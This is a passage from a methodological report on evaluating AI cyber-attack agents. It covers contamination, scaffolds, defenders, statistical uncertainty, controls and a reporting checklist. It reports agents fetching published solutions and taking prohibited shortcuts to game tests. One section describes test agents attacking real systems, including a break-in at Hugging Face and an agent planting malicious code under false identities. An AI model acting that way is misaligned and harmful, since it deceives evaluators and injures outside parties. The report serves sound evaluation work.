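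Irregular also tested both models on current, widely available software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared routes for the agent to find. Some tasks required discovering an unreported flaw. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the groups poorly predicted where the models would fail. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent respectively. Neither solved any in the hardest group, Elite.

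### Published solutions and other shortcuts

A published solution can inflate a score even if it isn't in the model's training data, because an agent with web access can look it up during the test. One team of Opus 4.6 agents captured 19 flags on Dante. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted 14 as legitimate and rejected the other five because the agents had fetched solutions from the web. Logs can show that an agent carried out an attack without looking up the answer during the test, but not whether the model remembered a solution from its training.

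OpenAI encountered a clearer case of recall on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser component. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI says exposure to historical flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to gain control of the program. It received full credit, although the task was meant to test whether it could exploit the given flaw.

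OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff (*Path to Astra*, 2026). noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score fell from 100 per cent on the old version to 39 per cent on the new one, and Sol's from 78.5 to 11.5 per cent.

Contamination may not explain all of these drops, because the scoring may also have changed. On the old version, a task earned full credit if any one of five attempts gained complete control, and partial credit for intermediate steps. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of gaining complete control. If 39 per cent is the success rate of a single attempt, and every task is equally hard, Astra would succeed at least once in five attempts on 92 per cent of tasks (1 − 0.61⁵). Most of the drop would then disappear. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI could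 score both versions the same way and include an older model whose knowledge cutoff predates both sets of flaws. If that model also did worse on the new set, the new flaws would probably be harder.

Contamination doesn't explain all of Astra's success. It found and used two previously unknown flaws during the new test, so no published solution could have existed. It also solved, within four attempts, 99.2 per cent of a set of reverse-engineering tasks whose programs had never been public.

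Agents can also break the rules of a test without knowing its answer in advance. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found prohibited shortcuts or workarounds in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs by five models. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, so the rates on full networks could be higher or lower. Evaluators should check how an agent reached the flag before counting the run as a success.

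One way to test for memorised solutions is to alter a public task without changing how to solve it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite Honarvar and colleagues, who generate families of challenges this way. The same method could be applied to a whole cyber range by changing the addresses, machine names, passwords and location of the records. An agent that explored the network should do about as well as before, while one that remembered the published solution should do worse.

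### Agent set-up and computing budget

The scaffold is the software that connects a language model to its tools. It passes the results of each command to the model, controls how much of the history the model receives, and may coordinate several copies of the model. A designer who keeps adjusting the scaffold until it works on one range has trained the agent on that range, even though the model's parameters never change.

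Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose their team set-up partly by comparing set-ups on the private ranges. They then used the one they judged best for further tests on the same ranges. On Dante, the team set-up had shown no verified advantage over a single agent. They could have checked whether the choice carries over by picking the set-up on one private range and testing it on the other.

An agent's score also depends on its budget of tokens, the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a range and finds that recent models would probably do better with more. In its tests of single skills, it allows only 2.5 million so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI acknowledges that this limit and its simple scaffold lead it to underestimate what the models can do.

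The token budget can also change how models compare. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. It then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps. An evaluator with a small token budget could have concluded that the two were equally capable. Plotting progress against tokens avoids this mistake, just as plotting it against practice episodes does for an agent that learns on arrival.

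Unequal time limits also make it hard to compare results between ranges. The agent had an hour on each MHBench network but about 48 hours on the larger private range, so its complete success on the private range and its failure on two MHBench networks don't show that the private range was easier. Cost also limits how much evaluators can test. A full attempt at an AISI range with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so ten attempts on each of 20 ranges would cost about $17,000 for one model.

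### Missing defenders

Most of these ranges have no defender. AISI warns that its ranges also lack common security tools and don't penalise an agent for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's single success on The Last Ones therefore shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network from the inside, but not that it could get through a well-defended one. Agents may also be worse at avoiding detection than at attacking. Astra succeeded in every attempt at Irregular's short network-attack tasks, but in only 52 per cent of attempts at Irregular's evasion tasks, where Sol succeeded in 51 per cent.

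Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added defenders, also built on language models, to two of the MHBench networks. Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every run, and it was also the defender in the runs that produced the flag counts below.

| Defence | EquifaxSmall, 6 hosts | EnterpriseA, 30 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 flags | 20 of 30 flags |
| Defender on one host | 4 of 6 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 flags, depending on the host |
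| Defender on every host | 0 of 6 flags | 0 of 30 flags |
| One defender with access to all hosts | 0 of 6 flags | 0 of 30 flags |

Protecting one host did little to stop the attacker, who could use another with the same flaw. Protecting every host stopped the attack completely, but on EnterpriseA the defenders did this by blocking so many connections that every server became unreachable, which would stop a real company from operating. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that active defenders will keep ranges challenging as models improve. But a test can't separate strong attackers from weak ones if they all score zero, just as it can't if they all score 100 per cent. A more useful range would require the defender to keep the company's services working.

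On the private company network, Opus 4.6 beat a defender that had a 30-minute head start, full documentation and administrator passwords. The defender changed the passwords of the company's user accounts but left the default ones on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system, found the new passwords in its logs, and used one to take over the company's central user directory. No fixed plan could have included this step, because the passwords changed during the exercise. This is good evidence that the agent could adapt to a changing network, though it comes from one session.

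How much the defender slowed the attack is less certain. The attacker took over six hosts in 12 hours with a defender present. In the better of two sessions without one, it took over 11 hosts in 4 hours, but in the other it also took over only six, partly because some workstations crashed.

The results from the private network of two organisations raise a similar doubt. The attacker eventually controlled 16 hosts when there was no defender and none when there was one. However, it had about 48 hours for the undefended attack, while the two defended sessions lasted only about seven and five hours. Two of the undefended sessions, of about four and ten hours, ended with only three hosts under its control. In the five-hour defended session, the defender, alias2-mini, put many of its protections in the wrong place, yet the attacker still failed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that failure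 mainly to strong passwords and other protections that were there from the start.

Comparing the best of several undefended sessions with a single defended one can make a useless defender look effective. If an attacker succeeds in 30 per cent of sessions with or without a defender, it has a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in four undefended sessions, but only a 30 per cent chance in a single defended session. Both conditions need the same number of sessions and the same time limit.

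### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several models under test attacked systems outside their test networks. OpenAI agents running a set of security exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents during its own security evaluations. AISI deliberately allowed internet access when it tested seven models on two ranges, and its *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer refused. Some task prompts had misled agents into believing they could succeed only by going beyond the task's intended scope. The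 Hugging Face break-in shows that the agents' skills weren't confined to the test networks, and AISI's experience shows that evaluators can misjudge both what a test requires of an agent and how the agent will use its internet access.

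## Measuring the loss and finding its cause

Many results so far are hard to interpret because the tests being compared differed in more than the network. Training times were unequal, some agents had hints that others lacked, or there was only one test network. An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by working in this order: state the claim, choose what will change between networks, generate the test networks and set them aside, record what each agent may know and do, run the controls, score the agents, diagnose the failures, and report. The early decisions have to be made before scoring because someone who has seen the scores may be tempted to decide that a network where the agent failed was unfair.

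### Stating the claim and locking away the test

A test could refute this invented claim: "After training on 200 company networks from this generator, the agent will win at least 70 per cent of episodes in new networks from the same generator with new address ranges, without further learning." The claim includes the training networks, the change, the measure and the threshold, and it rules out further learning.

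The claim should also make clear whether it covers only the tested networks or, as is nearly always the case for claims of transfer, a wider family. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, draws this distinction for AI benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is performance across the broader set of similar questions. The two can differ and need different calculations.

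Specifying what changed between training and testing means listing what stayed the same as well as what differed, including details unrelated to the network. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security, includes an experiment with automated defenders in a simulator where defender and attacker take turns. The experiment changed only who moved first. A defender trained to move first scored −17.2 when it did so and −72.7 when the attacker moved first, on a scale where 0 is perfect. If a simulator update had changed the turn order without anyone noticing, an evaluator could have blamed the network for the whole loss.

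The evaluator then generates three sets of networks: one for training, one for choosing settings and deciding when to stop, and one for the final test. Using different random seeds doesn't guarantee that the sets contain different networks. In their penetration-testing study, Becker and colleagues made 24 arrangements of each scenario by changing the order of four hosts. In two of the three scenarios, two of those hosts were interchangeable empty placeholders, so the 24 arrangements contained only 12 different networks, each appearing twice. In one of these scenarios, the agent trained on 18 arrangements and was tested on the other six as unseen networks. If the split was random, each of those six had a 78 per cent chance (18/23) of being identical to one in the training set.

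Information about the held-out arrangements also reached Becker and colleagues' agents in two less obvious ways. The researchers had picked each agent's settings by how well it did on all 24 arrangements, including those later held out. And when an agent failed on a held-out arrangement, they moved one arrangement from the test set into the training set and tried again. This is a reasonable way to find out how many arrangements an agent needs to train on, but it let test results influence the training.

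Choosing the best moment to stop can have a similar effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that some published Atari scores were the highest an agent reached at any point in training, while others came from the end. One method had looked better than an older one largely because of this difference, but the researchers' own runs strongly favoured the older one.

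It is safest for someone other than the agent's developers to hold the test networks. NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data inaccessible to model developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Recording what each agent may know and do

Lukáš and colleagues list, for each of their nine agents, whether it relied on a pretrained model, whether it could learn on the test network, which parts people had designed by hand, whether a program pruned its actions, and roughly how much computing each decision took. McFadden and colleagues recommend that every study include a brief summary of privileges and training budgets. For offensive agents, the summary should also cover the step limit, any action mask, and anything the agent received in advance from the test network, such as sample observations or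 a full list of actions. For language-model agents, it should also include the token budget and internet access.

The only reliable way to measure how much a privilege helped is to remove it and run the test again. Guesses can be wrong. McFadden and colleagues trained agents to disguise malware from a detector, some with access to the detector's internal state and some without, and access didn't guarantee better results.

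### Four controls

| Control | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Random agent with the same action list, mask and filters | How much the set-up achieves without any learning |
| Hand-written rule-based attacker | Whether learning improves on simple rules, and whether the test networks are harder |
| The same frozen agent on its training networks | Whether it learned anything that could transfer |
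| Specialist: the same design, trained on the test network | How well this design can do there |

In the malware experiment, the available actions were so effective that an agent choosing among them at random achieved much of the trained agents' performance. Only half of the papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed adequately separated what the agent had learned from what its set-up provided.

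A random agent is easy to beat, so Becker and colleagues also used Penbox, an automated testing tool that follows a decision tree, as a baseline. At each stage, Penbox performs an action on every machine it has found and can reach before moving to the next. Penbox and the two A3C agents in this table each solved all 24 arrangements of every scenario.

| Scenario | Fewest possible actions | Penbox | A3C, trained on this scenario | A3C, trained on all three |
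|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 9 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 22.3 |
| Wiretapping | 6 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| Reused password | 6 | 23.5 | 13.5 | 21.5 |

The agent trained on all three scenarios was slower than the decision tree in one of them and barely faster in another. A comparison with random actions would not have shown this. Becker and colleagues say that in the software-flaws scenario, a simple table matching exploits to services might make reinforcement learning unnecessary. But they wrote the decision tree, Penbox, with these scenarios in mind, so it had human knowledge that the agents had to acquire by trial and error.

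Action counts are comparable only when they cover the same networks. In the wiretapping scenario, Q-learning averaged 11 actions, about half as many as Penbox, but its average covers only the 14 arrangements it solved.

A rule-based attacker also helps check whether new network variants are a fair test. It isn't trained, so it can't have memorised the training networks. If its win rate falls along with the trained agent's, the test networks are probably harder than the training networks.

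The specialist takes the most work, because it needs its own training run on each test network. It should have the same design and privileges as the agent under test, and be trained until it stops improving. An undertrained specialist makes transfer look better than it is. Undertraining is a realistic worry, since 47 of the 66 papers in McFadden and colleagues' review didn't fully demonstrate that training had converged.

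### The gap and the normalised score

The generalisation gap needs only one of these controls, the agent's own score on its training networks. The normalised score uses two others to show how good its score on the unseen networks is:

normalised score = (unseen − random) / (specialist − random)

All three numbers come from the test networks. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than random actions, and 1 means it did as well as a specialist, an agent trained on those networks. *D4RL* (2020), a benchmark for learning from recorded data, uses the same formula, multiplied by 100, with an expert in each task as the upper reference. Using a specialist of the same design as the agent makes the score a measure of transfer, because the specialist's only advantage is having trained on the test networks.

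The win rates in this table are invented.

| Case | Seen | Unseen | Random | Specialist | Gap | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: learned, transfers partly | 90% | 46% | 6% | 86% | 44 points | 0.50 |
| B: never learned | 8% | 6% | 6% | 86% | 2 points | 0 |
| C: modest but steady | 60% | 54% | 6% | 86% | 6 points | 0.60 |
| D: like A, on harder test networks | 90% | 46% | 6% | 50% | 44 points | 0.91 |

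Agent B has the smallest gap but is useless. Agents A and D have the same gap for different reasons. A lost about half of what an agent of its design could achieve on the test networks. D lost very little, because even a specialist wins only half of its episodes there.

*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) compares methods that generate their own practice levels. Some of the resulting agents had small gaps because they did badly on both the original training levels and the test levels. They tended to do well on the kinds of levels their method had produced, so the gap would have been larger if "seen" had meant the levels they practised on. An evaluator should say which networks count as seen, especially when a program such as PLR or ACCEL chooses them.

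Kirk and colleagues suggest using the gap to break ties between agents with similar test scores, and to inform users who care more about predictable performance than about the highest average. Such a user might choose C over an agent that wins 95 per cent of episodes in training and 56 per cent on new networks.

The normalised score is unstable when the specialist does only slightly better than a random agent. If the random agent wins 6 per cent and the specialist 10 per cent, a change of two points in the unseen win rate moves the score by 0.5. Averaging the win rates over all networks before dividing keeps a few such networks from dominating the result. The score can also be negative, as it would be for the DQN agents that did worse than random after renumbering, or above 1 if varied training taught the agent something the specialist missed. Because the specialist is an imperfect reference,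 readers need the win rates as well.

### Why networks are the sample

Five hundred episodes in a single network, as in the renumbering test of DQN, provide little evidence of how the agent would do in another network. A short calculation shows how large the uncertainty is.

Suppose that an agent's true win rate varies between networks, with an average of p and a standard deviation of s. The evaluator tests K networks, with n episodes in each. The squared standard error of the measured average is then

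SE² = s²/K + p(1 − p)/(nK)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the true average for the whole family. The term s²/K reflects which networks happened to be in the test, and p(1 − p)/(nK) reflects luck within them. (Strictly, p(1 − p) should be p(1 − p) − s², but this makes little difference here.) Running more episodes in the same networks does nothing to s²/K. With s = 0.20 and p = 0.5, the results are:

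| Networks | Episodes in each | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 20.1 points |
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 20.0 points |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 5.2 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 3.6 points |

The same 500 episodes give a far better estimate when spread over 50 networks. An evaluator who ran them all in one network and treated them as independent samples of the family would report a standard error of 2.2 points, about nine times too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same mistake in language model tests with groups of related questions. Accounting for the groups can make the standard error more than three times as large.

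*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) explains that this correction is right when the population of interest contains groups beyond those in the sample, as it does for any claim about new networks. A company that only wants to know how an agent performs on its own 16 networks can test all of them and drop the term s²/K.

Nobody knows s in advance, but the evaluator can estimate the standard error by calculating a win rate for each network and dividing the standard deviation of those win rates by the square root of K. If the win rates of 16 networks have a standard deviation of 20.6 points, the standard error is 20.6/4, or about 5.2 points. With one network there is no standard deviation to calculate, so the largest source of error doesn't appear in the results. Simon and colleagues used 50 test networks at each density, so the choice of networks would contribute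 less than three points of standard error if s were 0.20.

Whether networks count as separate samples depends on the claim. Thirty variants of one company's network are thirty samples for a claim about variants of that network, but only one sample for a claim about networks across companies.

When an evaluator can apply the change to any network, as with new addresses, pairing makes the estimate of the loss much more precise. The evaluator runs the frozen agent in each network before and after the change and averages the differences in win rate. Suppose the win rate varies by 20 points between networks but the loss caused by the change varies by only 5. With 16 pairs and 100 episodes in each version, the standard error of the average loss is about 2.2 points. With two unrelated sets of 16 networks, it would be about 7.3 points.

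### Training runs and interval estimates

Two agents with the same design and the same training networks can end up with different policies, because training involves chance. This doesn't matter for a claim about a finished agent that someone intends to use. To support a claim about a design or a training method, however, the evaluator needs several trained agents and must add t²/R to the formula, where t is the standard deviation between training runs and R is the number of runs.

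Suppose t = 0.10 in the 16-network test above, and chance in training shifts an agent's score by the same amount in every network. The standard error is then about 11 points with one trained agent, 6.7 with five and 5.5 with twenty. With twenty agents, most of the remaining error comes from the networks, so more training runs would reduce it only slightly.

McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Two-thirds of the papers they reviewed didn't deal adequately with variation between runs. Even 20 runs may be too few. In one of their own experiments, they changed how an agent that tests websites describes its situation, and the share of vulnerabilities it found rose from 75.2 to 85.3 per cent, with 20 runs of each version. Their published intervals imply that, if the runs were independent, the true difference could be from about −8 to 28 points,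 although they call the improvement significant.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from a stratified bootstrap instead of a single average. For each task, this method draws a new set of runs at random from the actual ones, with repeats allowed. It then recalculates the average, repeats this many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages. In their tests, this worked well with ten runs, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

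This method keeps the list of tasks fixed, so its interval reflects random variation in training but not the choice of networks. To support a claim about new networks, the program should also resample the networks. Because each trained agent is tested on every network, the program should resample whole agents with all their scores instead of mixing scores from different agents.

Fixing the random seed can make an interval too narrow. The CAGE challenge scores every defender with the same seed, and Wolk and colleagues got 95 per cent intervals of only ±0.59 to ±1.63 for their defenders that way. Their tests without a fixed seed gave a much wider spread. Agarwal and colleagues object that fixed seeds don't show whether an agent would do as well with other seeds, and may favour some methods.

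Wolk and colleagues also found that running 5,000 trials instead of 1,000 left the variance unchanged. This is expected because variance measures how much individual episodes differ from one another. The extra trials still make the average more certain, cutting its standard error by more than half. Studies should therefore say whether a "±" describes the spread of episodes or the uncertainty in the average.

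An average can hide which networks the agent fails in. An agent that wins half its episodes in every network has the same win rate as one that always wins in half the networks and never in the rest, but only the second leaves some networks' owners with no protection. Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the share of results above each score, which shows this difference. They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. This suits comparisons between training methods, but a security evaluator has reason to care about the results it drops.

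### Action profiles

Action profiles, which Lukáš and colleagues call behavioural signatures, revealed the two patterns of failure in the renumbering test. An action profile is the share of each type of action at each step, among episodes that haven't finished:

share of type a at step t = unfinished episodes that use type a at step t / all unfinished episodes at step t

Suppose that 60 of 100 episodes are still running at step 20. The agent lists services in 45 of them (75 per cent), scans a network in nine (15 per cent) and tries an exploit in six (10 per cent). The evaluator draws one profile for the training networks and another for the unseen ones, with a line showing how many episodes are still running.

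| Problem | Profile on seen networks | Profile on unseen networks | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to learn | No orderly move from scanning to exploits to data | Also disorderly | Longer or better training |
| Stalled reconnaissance | Orderly, and episodes finish | Scanning and listing services until the step limit | A different description of the network, or more varied training |
| Invalid-action loop | Mostly orderly | Orderly at first, then the same or rejected actions again and again | A check that blocks repeated and invalid actions |

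The single-buffer DQN, for example, failed to learn. It did worse than the random agent even on a network it had seen, where its mix of actions stopped changing after step 18.

An agent can't exploit a service before finding it, so even a random agent begins with scans. A trained agent that starts by scanning may not have learned to do so, which is why a random agent's profile belongs in the comparison.

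The evaluator should count repeated and rejected actions separately, as Lukáš and colleagues did for their language-model agents, because the shares alone don't show whether an agent is stuck in a loop. An agent that tries the same failed exploit 50 times has the same shares as one that tries 50 different exploits.

The late steps of an action profile can mislead, because the successful episodes have already ended and only the slow and failing ones remain. LLM-BERT won almost equally often on the seen and unseen networks, but its profiles differed. On the seen network it mostly listed services for much of the episode, while on the unseen network it copied data far more often. Lukáš and colleagues suggest that it reached the final stage more often on the unseen network. The difference may instead arise because its wins were much quicker on the seen network, so they dropped out of that profile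 early and left mostly failures. Separate profiles for wins and losses would show whether the agent's behaviour had changed.

A profile shows where the agent fails but doesn't prove why. If the agent stalls in reconnaissance after renumbering, the evaluator can hide the addresses, restore the old order of hosts, or tell the agent which machine it needs to find next, and see which change lets it continue.

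### What may be concluded

A zero-shot failure shows that a frozen agent, with the privileges and number of steps it was given, did badly on networks like those in the test. It doesn't show that the agent is harmless. Kirk and colleagues expect that the ban on further learning can often be relaxed in real use, and an attacker has no reason to observe it. Becker and colleagues trained 1,296 A3C agents for eight million steps, and none came close to mastering all three scenarios together. But when they trained the 12 best for 200 million steps, one solved every arrangement. A safety evaluation therefore needs an adaptation curve as well as a zero-shot score, and should state the largest training budget tried.

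If an agent wins in none of 16 test networks, then at 95 per cent confidence it could still be able to win in up to 17 per cent of networks from the same family (0.83¹⁶ is about 0.05). Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 test networks without a win.

A high score is also limited evidence of transfer. McFadden and colleagues trained two versions of an agent that looks for database flaws in websites, one on unprotected sites only and one on a mixture that included sites that filter their input. On unprotected sites they performed almost identically, finding 88.7 and 88.5 per cent of flaws respectively. On filtered sites they found 29.8 and 41.1 per cent. Testing only on unprotected sites would not have revealed the drop, or which agent would cope better. Similarly, a high score on renumbered networks is evidence that an agent can handle renumbering, but little evidence that it can handle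 new flaws or an active defender.

If the agents have different privileges or budgets, comparing them also can't show which part of the better design improved performance, as in the renumbering test.

### A reporting checklist

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Training networks, wider family, measure and threshold, all written down before the test |
| Change | What differed, and what stayed fixed, including turn order and step limit |
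| Test networks | How many, how the evaluator kept them apart from training, and the check for duplicates |
| Privileges | Pretraining, hints, action masks, hand-written rules, tools and computing budget |
| Learning on arrival | None, or the number of practice episodes, actions and failed exploits |
| Controls | Random agent, rule-based attacker, same agent on seen networks, specialist |
| Scores | Seen and unseen win rates, gap, normalised score, steps, and the win rate in each network |
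| Uncertainty | Numbers of networks, episodes and training runs, and which of these the interval covers |
| Diagnosis | Action profiles for wins and losses, with repeated and rejected actions |
| Scope | Simulator or real software, defender present or absent, and changes not tested |
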